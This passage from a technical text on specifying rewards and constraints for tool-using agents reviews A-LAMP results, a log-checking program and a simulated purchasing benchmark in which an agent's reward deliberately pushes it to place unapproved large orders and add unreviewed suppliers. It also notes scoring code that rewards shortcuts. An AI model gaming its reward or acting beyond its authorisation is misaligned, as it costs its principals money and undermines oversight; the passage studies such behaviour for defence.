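The A-LAMP figures for the first two tasks come from a version without the confidence ratings. A-LAMP also used GPT-4o, so dividing the work into stages helped. But a correct model often didn't lead to a good policy. For stock management, every run produced a correct model, but only 30% produced a successful policy.

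"Correct" here covers the states, actions and reward, but not the constraints. The published cart example comes from a successful run, yet one of its extracted constraints forbids negative velocity, which would stop the cart from ever moving left. The car example states the objective as minimising total reward, although the reward is −1 per step. A car that never moved would be ideal under that objective, so testing an idle policy would have revealed the mistake. Both tasks have standard simulators, which probably kept these errors from affecting training.

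All five tasks differ greatly from the work of a tool-using agent. Their states are mostly short lists of numbers, their actions come from small fixed sets, and their descriptions give most of the rules. None involves free text, changing tools, hidden intentions or stakeholders who disagree. Stock management is the most similar to purchasing, and it had the lowest success rate. A-LAMP is stronger evidence for checking each stage separately than for leaving the specification to language models.

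### Checking the records against the constraints

A specification also has to work in the harness. Besanson wrote a program that compares the record of a run with the declared constraints. For each action, it checks that

- the system evaluated every constraint that applied;
- it did so at a suitable point, so that no hard constraint relied on the prompt alone;
- the response to each violation was the declared one;
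- the record identifies the people and agents on whose authority the action took place.

The program needs no language model, and its running time grows with the number of actions times the number of constraints. A designer can use it on test runs before optimisation. It can't detect unrecorded actions, so someone still has to inspect the system for ways the agent could act without being recorded.

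Besanson used the program on a simulated purchasing task with 1,000 orders per run and 50 random seeds. The simulated agent's reward was the total amount spent, which deliberately pushed it to break the rules. These are some of the average results per run:

| Method | Large orders without approval | Orders over the soft spending limit | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
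| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Policy-as-code | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

In policy-as-code, a general rule engine evaluates the company's rules, which are written as code. SARC had no hard violations and 89.5% fewer soft-limit overruns than the policy-as-code baseline. The program found no discrepancies in SARC's records.

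SARC had no hard violations, but this result is almost guaranteed by the assumptions that predicates are exact and enforcement never fails. The two simpler methods that checked large orders in advance also had none. When the predicate missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, SARC let through an average of 3.66 violations per run.

Besanson also says that the task is synthetic and that soft-limit overruns fell because of a declared response that slows down later orders. The policy-as-code baseline had no such response, and would probably have done about as well with one. The comparison shows that declaring a response matters, but not that SARC enforces one better than other methods do. Besanson reports the added delay per step and the number of cases sent to people, but not how much spending the slowdown held back. At six minutes per case, 160 cases take reviewers 16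 hours.

### What the checks can't show

A specification can pass every check and still not describe what people want, because the logs, rankings and rules that people supplied for the checks can all leave out the same thing. If nobody mentions that the company prefers local suppliers, the reward omits that preference and no test episode reveals the gap. Knox and colleagues include missing attributes among their warnings because leaving something out of a reward makes the agent indifferent to it.

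People also judge only the episodes they see. A buyer may approve of each of 50 orders and still object that together they give all the company's business to one supplier. Similarly, Besanson points out that a system can produce perfect records while following an incorrect reading of the law.

The designer can reduce this risk by showing episodes to people who didn't help write the specification and by starting with a small number of real requests, though neither step proves that the specification is right.

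### When to check again and when to optimise again

Checking usually takes much less time and compute than training, so the designer should repeat the relevant checks after every change. The designer needs to optimise again only if the current policy now breaks a constraint or performs much worse than the best available policy.

| Change | What to check again | When to optimise again |
|---|---|---|
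| A tool appears or changes | Its declaration and costs, and the search for bad episodes | The agent misuses the tool or loses much by ignoring it |
| A tool disappears | Whether some policy still meets every constraint | The policy relied on the tool |
| The harness or scoring code changes | The replay, the hand-written policies and the search for bad episodes | The agent performs worse, or the old code rewarded a shortcut |
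| The mix of requests or suppliers changes | The estimated risks, and whether new states appear | A measured cost exceeds its budget, or the best policy changes |
| Stakeholders renegotiate | The ranking of episodes and the effect of the new numbers | The preferred decisions change |
| A law or contract changes | The predicate, its response and the reviewers' workload | The agent keeps proposing actions that the harness now blocks |

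Changes outside the company can also break tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use, had broken because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points, although the agent was no worse than before, so retraining it would have been the wrong response. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends versioning tasks, environments and checking programs together, which makes such a mismatch easier to find.

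Some changes to the reward, such as raising the buyer's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 in Section 7, don't affect decisions. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either, as long as the designer multiplies any penalties by that number too. If the purchasing agent's rewards doubled but the penalty for an unauthorised payment stayed at 80, the agent would approve everything.

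After a change in the law, the company should update the harness at once, because training takes time and doesn't guarantee compliance. Besanson recommends that every predicate have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes. The company should also recalculate how many cases people will have to review. In Besanson's simulation, about 27 of every 1,000 orders exceed €50,000. If a new rule halved the threshold to €25,000, about 88 would exceed it, assuming the same distribution of amounts.

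After a disappointing training run, the designer should change the reward only if the agent's behaviour reveals something new about what people want, and should otherwise work on the training method. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the agent behaved well, but a reward tuned this way may suit only one algorithm and one test environment.
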